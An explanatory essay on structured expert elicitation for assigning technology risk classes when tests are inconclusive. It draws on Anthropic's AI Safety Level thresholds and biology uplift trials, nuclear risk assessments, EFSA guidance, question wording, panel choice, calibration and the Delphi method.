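# Structured expert elicitation for classifying technology risk when metrics are not robust

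## Why experts are asked to classify risk when tests cannot settle it

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting experts' judgements, mostly as probabilities, by a fixed and documented method that outsiders can review and repeat. An organiser picks a panel of experts, asks each of them the same carefully worded questions, and merges the answers by a rule fixed in advance. Nuclear regulators took it up in the 1980s, and the European Food Safety Authority has a full protocol for it. It is usually used for quantities that matter for a decision but that nobody can measure well enough, or soon enough, to decide by measurement alone.

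Many decisions about technology risk are classifications. A regulator, or a company that regulates itself, assigns a technology to one of a few ordered risk classes, and the class determines the precautions. With a good test, this is routine because the result can be compared with a limit. It is harder when two careful people can assign different classes based on the same results.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

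The AI company Anthropic had this problem with its Claude models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon. These sets, called AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), worked as risk classes. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and explained that the preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a level, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to provide "dispositive answers".

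In biology, for example, Claude models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this middle ground the "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives an example. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (plus or minus 11 points), and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (plus or minus 13). Uplift is the gain from having the technology, measured here as the ratio of a group's score to the control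 group's. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was an uplift of 2.8 times, which in this trial means a score of 70%.

Sonnet 4 falls below that threshold even at the top of its error band. Opus 4's average of 2.53 times is also below it, but its error band, from 50% to 76%, includes the threshold. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made critical errors in the plan. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 but placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out the danger.

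That looks like a reasonable call, and *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, largely agreed with it. It is still a judgement, and Anthropic has since come to rely more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out a different threshold, the automation of AI research, takes assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledged that the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. By September, in a company report quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic wrote of its current models and dangerous biological research that "the evidence is no longer certain".

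If judgement fills the gap, it matters who makes it and what record they leave. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, making the case for the rewritten policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this gave the company a reason not to make such a declaration. Structured elicitation can make the judgement explicit enough for someone else to check, though it adds no new measurement of the model.

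### Three ways a metric fails

A metric can fail to settle a technology's risk class because it is saturated, because it measures something other than the harm, or because its results arrive after the technology has changed. Biology tests for AI have had all three problems, sometimes in the same test.

A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer shows whether they are below a threshold. Ho and Berg found that AI systems mostly trailed human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 but had clearly overtaken them by mid-2025, with near-perfect scores on most. They consider a poor score on such a test reassuring and a good one "highly ambiguous". A test can be saturated without perfect scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions, expert virologists average 22.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Every model in Anthropic's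 comparison beats the experts, so the company reports the figure only to track the trend.

Harder tests are an obvious remedy, and in early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for evaluations that could "rule in" a serious risk as well as rule one out. But a test result sets only a lower bound on a system's ability, so a low score is less reassuring than it seems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. On one class of flaw, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5% of the time. With better supporting software, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

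A test may also measure the wrong thing. ProtocolQA, one of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, tests whether a model can spot errors that the test's makers planted in published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Anthropic says it has related doubts about its own results because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and it has to test on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

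*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of the gap between test scores and laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Leading models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, but 4 of the 77 people with the models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them.

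So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its result therefore does not prove safety. A pooled analysis estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a mild hindrance to a large help. The trial was also only a stand-in for a real attack, because participants did the steps separately in a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to get the materials and combine the steps.

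The quick tests saturate, and the tests that come closer to the real harm take so long that newer models can come out before the results do. Two came out during the eight-week trial, and by the time the paper appeared the following February, Anthropic's best model was three releases past Opus 4, which the trial had started with. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk at the frontier. Anthropic likewise blames the length of such studies for much of the ambiguity in its extra evidence. For its February figures on Opus 4.6, the company reused the planning trial on Opus 4 rather than repeating it, and it applies ASL-3 to any model at least as capable.

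### Probability, calibration and the other basic terms

A probability in this field is a degree of belief. An expert who gives a 20% chance that a pipe will fail before the reactor vessel does is as confident of that as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls among 100. The figure cannot be an observed frequency, because nobody has observed a hundred reactor meltdowns.

Experts usually estimate an unknown number by giving quantiles, values that the number falls below with a stated probability. Suppose that before the trial an organiser had asked a biologist how many of the 77 novices with AI help would finish, and she had answered 2, 12 and 35 for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She would be saying there was a 5% chance that fewer than 2 would finish, a 50% chance that fewer than 12 would, and a 5% chance that more than 35 would. In the trial 4 finished, which is within her range.

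One such hit is little evidence of how well calibrated she is. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events or claims turn out true, so judging it takes many answers. If she gives ranges like this for twenty quantities, about eighteen of the ranges should contain the true value. If only ten do, she is overconfident, a bias that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman considered the most significant of all.

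A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A colleague who says 90% on some days and 5% on others is just as well calibrated if it rains at those rates, and is also sharper, meaning that the stated probabilities are more concentrated. Cooke's model, which weights experts by their past accuracy, measures sharpness with an information score.

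Uncertainty can come from chance or from lack of knowledge, and experts who do not say which they mean will misunderstand each other. No amount of study will predict the next roll of a die, but a few thousand rolls would settle whether the die is loaded. In the AI case, whether a particular novice succeeds is partly luck, while the amount a given model raises the average novice's success rate is a fixed number that nobody knows.

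Decision-makers define risk classes and the thresholds between them. A town that closes its beach when the bacteria count passes a limit has two risk classes, open and closed, and the limit is the threshold. AI thresholds seldom have a unit as convenient as a bacteria count. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Experts can estimate how much a model helps, but deciding how much help is significant is partly a choice about what society will tolerate.

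French, Hanea and colleagues (2021) insist in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* that experts give opinions on the science of the situation and leave value judgements to whoever decides. They also distinguish experts who advise an outside decision-maker from experts who must decide and answer for the result themselves. Advisers are free of many of the pressures that might bias them. Staff who judge whether their own company's model is dangerous are in the second group.

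### How it differs from a poll, a committee and a tournament

An opinion poll measures what a population thinks, whereas an expert elicitation uses people's judgment to learn about something else. Its results therefore depend more on who the participants are, what evidence they have seen and how the question is worded than on how many take part. Staff surveys at AI companies do not fit neatly into either category, and METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that one such survey at Anthropic gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

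Committees and some forms of elicitation both gather experts to discuss evidence, but committees usually don't preserve individual judgements. The members agree on a sentence, which the most senior or most stubborn of them may have shaped, and a reader cannot tell whether everyone thought the danger unlikely or half of them thought it probable. French and colleagues want a protocol settled before anyone answers, a report detailed enough for others to review, and a record of the experts' reasoning alongside their numbers.

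In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A survey run alongside the laboratory trial asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) what share of novices would finish. They predicted 12% without AI help and 27% with it. Within months, the trial showed that 6.6% had finished without it and 5.2% with it. But the target question, the one the decision depends on, often cannot be answered in time. Nobody will run an experiment to show whether a model would have helped a terrorist, and a regulator who waits for an attack will act too late. Some forms of elicitation therefore test their experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

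### From RAND to NUREG-1150

The RAND Corporation, which grew out of work for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The method questions experts anonymously over several rounds and gives them summarised feedback between rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The question was clearly important, but testing the answers would have required a nuclear attack.

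Civilian nuclear power raised the same difficulty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of severe accidents when commercial plants had almost no experience of them, and its analysts filled many gaps with expert estimates. The study did not include a comprehensive analysis of the uncertainty in its results. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* credits the commission's next major assessment with correcting this.

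That assessment, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks*, is known as NUREG-1150 and covers five American nuclear plants. The commission circulated a version in 1987 and issued the final report in 1990. According to *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on the method, the assessment used expert opinion because many of the phenomena were too rare or too severe to be settled by experiment or observation.

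Elicitation on this scale was laborious, so the organisers used it only for the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk. Hora and Iman (1989) describe a ten-step process that begins with the selection of experts and issues. The organisers sought a diversity of opinion on the panels, trained the experts to counter known biases, and preserved their uncertainty in the findings. Each panel covered a different part of the accident. According to Sandia National Lab's *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, the panel for events inside the reactor vessel considered six issues, including whether overheated pipework would fail before the vessel did. The panels had one advantage over anyone classifying AI systems today, which was that the five plants had changed little by the time the experts gave their answers.

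In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, published *Experts in Uncertainty*, which asked when experts' numerical judgments can be treated as science. French and colleagues list his four conditions. Reviewers must be able to see all the data and reproduce the result. Experts' numbers must be subject to empirical quality controls. The method must encourage experts to state what they really think, and nobody may prejudge the experts before processing their answers. The demand for empirical control led to Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their scores on seed questions. More than 150 published studies had used the model by 2021. Critics, including French, had found fault with the conditions, but nobody had proposed a rival set.

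## Writing the questions and choosing the panel

"Is this model dangerous?" is a poor question to put to a panel. Two biologists who agree on every fact could answer it differently, because one takes "dangerous" to mean that the model could help somebody and the other that it probably will. Averaging their answers would mix two questions. Before anyone estimates anything, the organiser has to replace the name of the risk class with target questions that everybody understands in the same way.

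### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the whole future and how any experiment would turn out. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what the organiser meant. "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" fails because she would need to know which part of Paris and how much rain counts. "Will the gauge at the Montsouris weather station collect at least one millimetre of rain tomorrow?" passes. "Is the risk high?" fails because she would need to know what counts as high.

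The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) similarly tells organisers, in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), to ask for quantities that are in principle observable and preferably familiar to the experts. These two aims can conflict, as EFSA's worked example shows. Analysts need the growth rate of an imaginary bacterium in imported food between the border and the consumer. People who handle the food think in levels of contamination, so the organisers ask what the level will be at the end user if a consignment arrives with 100 bacterial units per gram. The analysts then divide the answer by 100.

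A clairvoyant would have to ask which consignment the question means, since some travel further and get warmer than others. The organisers considered asking what level only 5% of consignments would exceed, which avoids this problem, but rejected that version as harder for the experts. Instead they planned to remind the experts that their uncertainty should cover both the differences between journeys and the gaps in knowledge about the bacterium. That trade-off is reasonable, but it depends on every expert following the reminder.

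### Rewriting a question about an AI model

The question "Could this model significantly help a novice make a biological weapon?" is close to the wording of Anthropic's threshold, but the clairvoyant would need many clarifications before answering it.

An expert on the panel would want to know who counts as a novice, since the word could cover a school-leaver or a chemist. The organiser might define a novice as an adult who holds a science degree and has never worked in a laboratory. The outcome is harder to define, because no one will observe novices making weapons. The organiser needs a stand-in, such as finishing all the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, judged by graders who do not know which participants had the model.

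"Help" also needs a baseline. In late 2026 a person with ordinary internet access already has capable AI models. The organiser can compare the new model with internet access where AI tools are blocked, which measures how much AI contributes in total, or with the best model already on sale, which measures what this release adds. The choice can decide the risk class, because a model could look alarming on one comparison and harmless on the other.

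Then come time, safeguards and working conditions. Participants might have eight weeks, starting on a stated date, because people get better at using a given model. Removing the model's safeguards gives an estimate of what it could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way round them, while leaving them in place gives an estimate of what an ordinary customer could do. The organiser also has to say whether the laboratory is stocked, whether participants get any training with the model, and how to count people who give up. The rewritten question might read:

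> Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a laboratory recruits 200 adults who hold a science degree and have never worked in a laboratory. Each person has eight weeks, the necessary supplies, and internet access with AI tools blocked. Half, chosen at random, also get the model with its safeguards removed and two hours of training in how to use it. Anyone who gives up counts as not finishing. How many of the 100 people without the model will finish all the core tasks, and how many of the 100 with it will?

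The clairvoyant can answer that question with two numbers. The new wording omits "significantly" because the decision-maker should decide how large a difference matters. The organiser should also leave out any threshold, such as Anthropic's old figure of 2.8 times, because experts' answers would drift towards it.

The drawback of this precision is that the panel is now estimating the result of a trial. An expert could get both numbers right and the risk class could still be wrong, if real attackers differ from the recruits or if the hard part of an attack lies outside the tasks. Vague wording would leave that problem in place and make the error harder to find. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong, whereas someone who forecasts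 a tenfold rise can compare it with the next year's losses.

Detail can also mislead. EFSA warns that people sometimes judge a narrowly described event more probable than a broad one, although it must be less probable. A vivid story about a particular group attacking a particular city may therefore raise estimates. In the rewritten question, the details are either conditions that the expert takes as given or rules for counting successes, so they distort estimates less.

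### When to split a question

EFSA advises organisers to decide whether to split a question based on what the experts know. Suppose a regulator needs the weight of infected meat that enters the food chain. If slaughterhouse staff know how many animals are infected, and vets know how much of each animal would be affected, the organiser should ask each group for its part and multiply the answers. If the only evidence comes from food inspectors who see the meat itself, it may be better to ask for the total directly.

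Murray and colleagues split the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask how the estimates change if a model reaches a given score on a test. An organiser can reuse such conditional estimates when the next model's score arrives, provided the test has not saturated.

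Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps and the panel gives each a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But if anyone skilled enough for the first step can nearly always manage the rest, the attack's chance of success is close to 50%. The organiser therefore has to ask for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded.

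EFSA gives a smaller example in which the same mistake changes the conclusion. A mosquito spray leaves between 0% and 4% of the insects alive, with every value equally likely, and a farmer sprays twice. Multiplying the two middle estimates of 2% gives 0.04% survival, just under an assumed level of concern of 0.05%. But the two survival rates are probably the same unknown number, because the spray and the insects are the same. Squaring every value in the range and averaging the results gives 0.053%, which is above the level of concern, and the chance of exceeding that level is about 44%.

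The two numbers in the rewritten AI question are linked too. An expert who thinks the tasks are very hard will give low figures for both groups, and the organiser needs to know how the figures vary together to work out the ratio. The organiser can find this out by asking for the number without the model first, and then asking, "If 10 people finished without it, how many would finish with it?"

Every split adds questions, and experts get tired. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) suggests no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. To choose the questions, EFSA has analysts make a rough estimate of every quantity in the risk model, then move each one between a low and a high value while holding the others fixed. The panel then estimates the quantities that change the final risk most.

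### How a verbal answer goes wrong

Experts often prefer to answer in words because they worry that a number will look more exact than their knowledge is, or that the public will misread it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to address both concerns by giving its words fixed meanings, so that "very likely" in its reports means a probability above 90%.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. In every sample, they gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

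Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) then used the American answers to work out which ranges came closest to the way people use the words every day:

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Range closest to everyday use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, tested the two sets of definitions on British and Australian readers. Their interpretations agreed with the IPCC's ranges 26% of the time and with the ranges built from ordinary usage only about 40% of the time. Printing the numbers next to the words helped, and brought the interpretations of readers in different languages closer together.

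Those were members of the public, but EFSA reports that accountants, pathologists and vets also differ over what such words mean. Each person uses the words fairly consistently, but the meanings vary from person to person. A panel whose members all answer "unlikely" may therefore disagree without knowing it, and nobody can use their answers in calculations. EFSA recommends numbers wherever experts will give them, and one standard scale of words where they won't.

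### Numbers, and the biases that come with them

EFSA's guidance stresses that experts construct their probabilities when asked, rather than recalling figures they already have in mind, so how they are asked affects the result.

One effect is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen or said pulls their next answer towards it. If an organiser asks for the chance that more than 10% of a herd is infected, an expert who was sure the figure was below 5% may start to take 10% seriously. Another is availability, in which people give more weight to what they remember easily. French and colleagues note that people overestimate the probability of horrific events because they are easy to recall, which is a concern for any panel on weapons or catastrophes.

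The usual remedies for availability bias and anchoring conflict. EFSA wants experts to review all the relevant evidence before they answer, to counter availability bias. Hemming and colleagues worry that experts will anchor on that evidence, so they would withhold it until after the first private estimates, which experts in the IDEA protocol can revise after a discussion. Withholding it has some appeal for AI panels, since experts could easily anchor on a striking benchmark score. But company staff may have seen unpublished results that outsiders have not, in which case the outsiders' first estimates will be worth little. Giving everyone the same evidence before the final estimate matters most.

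Researchers have measured overconfidence more than any other bias. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) ran three studies in which 79 specialists estimated disease rates or the numbers of marine invertebrates. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the true value only 68.1% of the time, which the researchers describe as a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

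Budescu and Du compared three levels of confidence in 2007 and found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. This is a problem for elicitation because organisers who ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles get a 90% range, and the danger usually lies in the tails. EFSA cautions that much of this literature is based on students answering questions outside their expertise.

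An organiser who asks for a single probability cannot tell how uncertain the expert is. Someone who says 10% after years of study gives the same answer as someone who guesses 10%. For one-off events, Hemming and colleagues therefore ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, and then the best guess.

For quantities, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are more informative, and organisers can score them directly against known answers, as Cooke's model requires. But many experts find them unnatural. Asking for each end of the range separately helps a little, probably because people then search their memories twice. Hu and Simmons (2023) credit Soll and Klayman with showing this benefit in 2004.

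The four-step format lets experts choose their own level of confidence. The organiser asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then how sure the expert is that the range contains the true value, from 50% to 100%. An expert who answers below 50% would be saying that the true value is probably outside the range, which people seldom mean.

The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose a biologist, asked how many of 100 novices will finish, gives a lowest estimate of 6, a highest of 24 and a best guess of 12, and is 60% sure the true number falls in that range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 4 to 28.

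Experts often ask why they should choose a confidence level if the analyst is going to change it. People seem better at judging how confident they are in a range they have already drawn than at drawing a range to match a set level. In two of their studies, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence with this format than when they fixed the level in advance. The average reduction was moderate (0.61 standard deviations), but with so few experts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

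The stretching is crude. If the biologist's uncertainty followed a bell curve, widening a 60% range to 80% would take a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.33, so the new range is still rather narrow. Hemming and colleagues use the rule mainly to make answers comparable for discussion, and invite experts to correct the result. They also leave open whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode. An organiser who needs a full probability distribution has to settle that before asking the questions.

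Asking for the extremes before the best guess may reduce errors slightly, but the evidence is weak. The order is meant to stop people anchoring on their best guess. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested it in three experiments with 550 members of the public. People who gave their best guess last had smaller errors in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points, but the difference was significant in only one. Their ranges were no better calibrated. Asking in this order takes no extra effort, but an organiser shouldn't count on it to correct overconfidence.

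### Who should be on the panel

EFSA has organisers list the knowledge they need before they consider any names. For the imaginary bacterium, they look for a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector, two quality inspectors and an importer. The importer knows how the food travels but may never have measured contamination, so the organisers plan to make that person an adviser who need not give numbers.

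A panel for the AI question would need people who test models and people who study attackers. It would also need people who teach lab work to beginners, since the specialists and superforecasters who forecast the 2025 trial greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

EFSA sets a minimum of five experts. It also quotes Willy Aspinall, who found from running more than 20 panels that 8 to 15 experts were enough, since more people added cost without changing the findings much. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20. These numbers only make sense if the experts differ. EFSA warns that adding people with similar opinions makes a group more confident but no more accurate, so thirty colleagues from one AI company may be less useful than ten people from different fields.

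Eminence is a poor guide to who will estimate well. According to Hemming and colleagues, the best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that record. In one of Aspinall's panels, on dam failure, practising engineers did better than academics on the test questions. EFSA says long experience can count against an expert if the field has changed since they gained most of it. AI could change enough for this to happen within a year.

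Knowing a subject is also different from being able to express uncertainty about it in probabilities. EFSA treats subject knowledge as essential and skill with probabilities as desirable, on the grounds that organisers can teach the latter. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers will be known soon, for example about the weather or stock prices. Superforecasters have proven skill with probabilities but often know little about the subject, which is a reason to put them on a panel with specialists.

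Conflicts of interest are harder to handle. EFSA has a policy on declaring interests for its permanent scientific panels and wants them to have a balanced range of perspectives. For an elicitation, its guidance suggests including as wide a range of vested interests as possible. That suits AI, because many of the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that will sell them, and excluding them would lose what they know. The organiser can publish their affiliations and show their answers separately, so that readers can see whether company staff are consistently less worried than everyone else.

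Elicitation protocols differ on how much to publish about individual experts. Cooke's conditions include open access to the experts' names and assessments. EFSA reports individual judgements anonymously because people may hold back if others can use their words against them, though it concedes that experts who face no consequences may be careless. Hemming and colleagues give each expert a codename and suggest asking permission to publish names and credentials. If the panel and the field are both small, readers may be able to guess who gave which judgement even without names.

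Organisers often find experts by asking the ones they already have for suggestions, which tends to fill the panel with friends. To counter this, EFSA suggests asking each expert to name someone they disagree with. If nobody from the other side will take part, the organiser should ask the panel to consider that side's arguments, and should state in the report that the side was not represented.

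## The Delphi method and other ways to let experts revise

An organiser with a clear question and a good panel could collect one private answer from each expert and average them, but the experts would have no chance to learn from each other. They could learn from each other in a meeting, but a professor who speaks first may settle the answer for everyone. The Delphi method tries to let experts learn from each other without giving one person that much influence. Two later protocols, IDEA and SHELF, bring back some of the conversation.

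### A Delphi study, step by step

Suppose nine experts have to estimate how many of 100 novices with a new AI model will finish a set of laboratory tasks.

The organiser begins by sending everyone the question, the definitions and the evidence, and by answering queries about the wording, so that everyone answers the same question. In the classical version, the first round is open. The experts name the issues they think important, and the organiser turns these into a questionnaire. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, report that most studies skip this round for simplicity. The panel then has no chance to point out important issues that the organiser has missed.

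Each expert then answers alone and gives reasons. Suppose the answers are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 30 and 45. No expert has seen another's number, so none can anchor on it or defer to the person who gave it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, treats this anonymity as the point of the design because it stops the most senior participant from setting the answer in round one. The organiser knows who wrote what, so the experts are anonymous only to each other.

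The organiser then sends back a summary of the answers, along with the experts' reasons, without names. Here the median is 8, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers, are 5 and 15. The expert who said 45 may have written that the model can spot a mistake from a phone photo of the bench, and the one who said 2 that beginners tend to lose their cell cultures to contamination. Talkative panellists get no more weight in the summary than quiet ones, because every answer counts. Olaf Helmer of RAND described a version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg 1967) in which only people whose answers fell outside the quartiles had to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright tentatively suggest asking everyone for reasons, since two experts can reach the same number by different routes.

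Everyone answers again in private, so an expert can move from 30 to 20 without doing so in front of colleagues who heard her defend 30. Suppose the new answers are 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 40. The quartiles have moved closer together, to 6 and 12, and the median is still 8.

The organiser should decide before the first round when to stop. Otherwise it is easy to stop when the answer is convenient, or to keep sending questionnaires until the dissenters give up. The usual criterion is stability, which means that the answers have stopped changing much, though they can still be far apart. If the expert who said 40 has good grounds for it, further rounds will only wear her down, and Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold them in the hope of forcing a consensus.

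The recommendation to use three rounds rests on thin evidence. In one study accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. Experts also drop out after each round, and it isn't clear whether those who leave are the worst forecasters or just the busiest.

Finally, the organiser reports the group's answer, normally the median or mean of the last round, with every expert weighted equally, unlike in Cooke's classical model. In this example the median is 8 and the mean is about 12, so the organiser needs to choose between them beforehand. Neither figure alone shows that one expert said 40. A useful report also gives the spread in each round, the experts' main reasons, how the organiser defined an expert, how many experts dropped out, and the stopping rule.

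### The RAND bombing estimate

The best-known early use of the method is RAND's bombing experiment of the early 1950s, in which seven experts took the part of Soviet planners. The panel of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer answered five questionnaires, sent out roughly a week apart. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) could publish only an abridged account of the experiment, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

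According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the final ones from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to just over 2.

Unlike most organisers now, Dalkey and Helmer tried to conceal each expert's estimates from the others. They passed on data that one of the experts had asked for and factors that one of them thought relevant. An economist who had forgotten about a bottleneck in steel production could learn of it without learning whether his own number was high or low. That makes it less likely that the experts were just moving towards the middle of the group, although the organisers could still have steered them somewhat by choosing what to pass on.

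In the experiment, repeated questioning brought seven experts' estimates much closer together, but there was no true number to check them against, so it is unknown whether the estimates became more accurate.

### Why estimates move between rounds

Experts' estimates nearly always converge over successive rounds. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that when first-round estimates were widely spread, the spread usually narrowed in every later round, with most of the narrowing between the first and second. Accuracy also improved in the cases he could check.

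An expert may revise an answer because a colleague gave a good reason, or because most of the panel answered differently. Both kinds of revision narrow the spread. But suppose everyone moves halfway towards the median without learning anything. If the median is 8, an answer of 45 becomes 26.5 and an answer of 2 becomes 5. The spread halves, so the panel looks twice as certain, but the median is still 8 because the experts are in the same order. The median improves only if the experts who are wrong move more than those who are right.

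Estimates in a Delphi panel sometimes become more accurate over successive rounds. An expert with solid grounds for an answer should keep it, while someone who is guessing has little reason to and will drift. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which computing staff and naval personnel estimated facts from inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on questions in their fields and fell on the others. If everyone on a panel is guessing, the median is only the middle guess, and nobody has an informed answer for the others to move towards.

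The type of feedback matters as well. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared three versions of the second stage, in which people saw the group's averages, saw other people's reasons without any averages, or answered again with no feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, and their group improved the most. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy.

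Two earlier experiments had found that showing people averages worked no better than letting them answer again on their own, and could even be worse. A panel's convergence after seeing its own median is therefore weak evidence that its answers improved. On an AI panel, the narrower spread could make a model look clearly below a threshold when no panelist has learned anything new about it. Publishing the first-round answers, and the reasons people gave for changing them, lets outsiders judge whether panelists had good reasons to change their answers or just moved toward the median.

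### Delphi against committees and averages

The standard summary of the evidence is a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. They collected experiments that compared Delphi groups with two obvious alternatives:

| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averages of people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

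In their 2001 chapter, the same two researchers count one tie between Delphi and ordinary groups instead of two, which changes nothing important. They describe Delphi as substantially more accurate than ordinary groups but only somewhat more accurate than averages.

The comparison with averages is the more demanding one. A Delphi panel's first round already provides a simple average, so the 12 wins suggest that the later rounds are usually worth the effort. But the number of wins doesn't measure how large the gains were. Most of the participants were students, some answered almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and the experimenters usually used a cut-down version with averages as the only feedback. Rowe and Wright think this may have led researchers to underestimate the method. They also admit a harsher interpretation, that the studies tested several different techniques under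 one name. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

A much more hostile assessment came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, which became the book *Delphi Critique* the following year, Sackman (1974) judged about 150 Delphi studies by the professional standards for psychological tests and opinion questionnaires. He found vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and no repeatable way of deciding who counted as an expert. In many cases experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers. He described the consensus the studies reported as "manipulated group suggestion". His main objection was that organisers almost never compared the answers with anything outside the panel, so the accuracy of the method was "necessarily suspect". He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated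 it.

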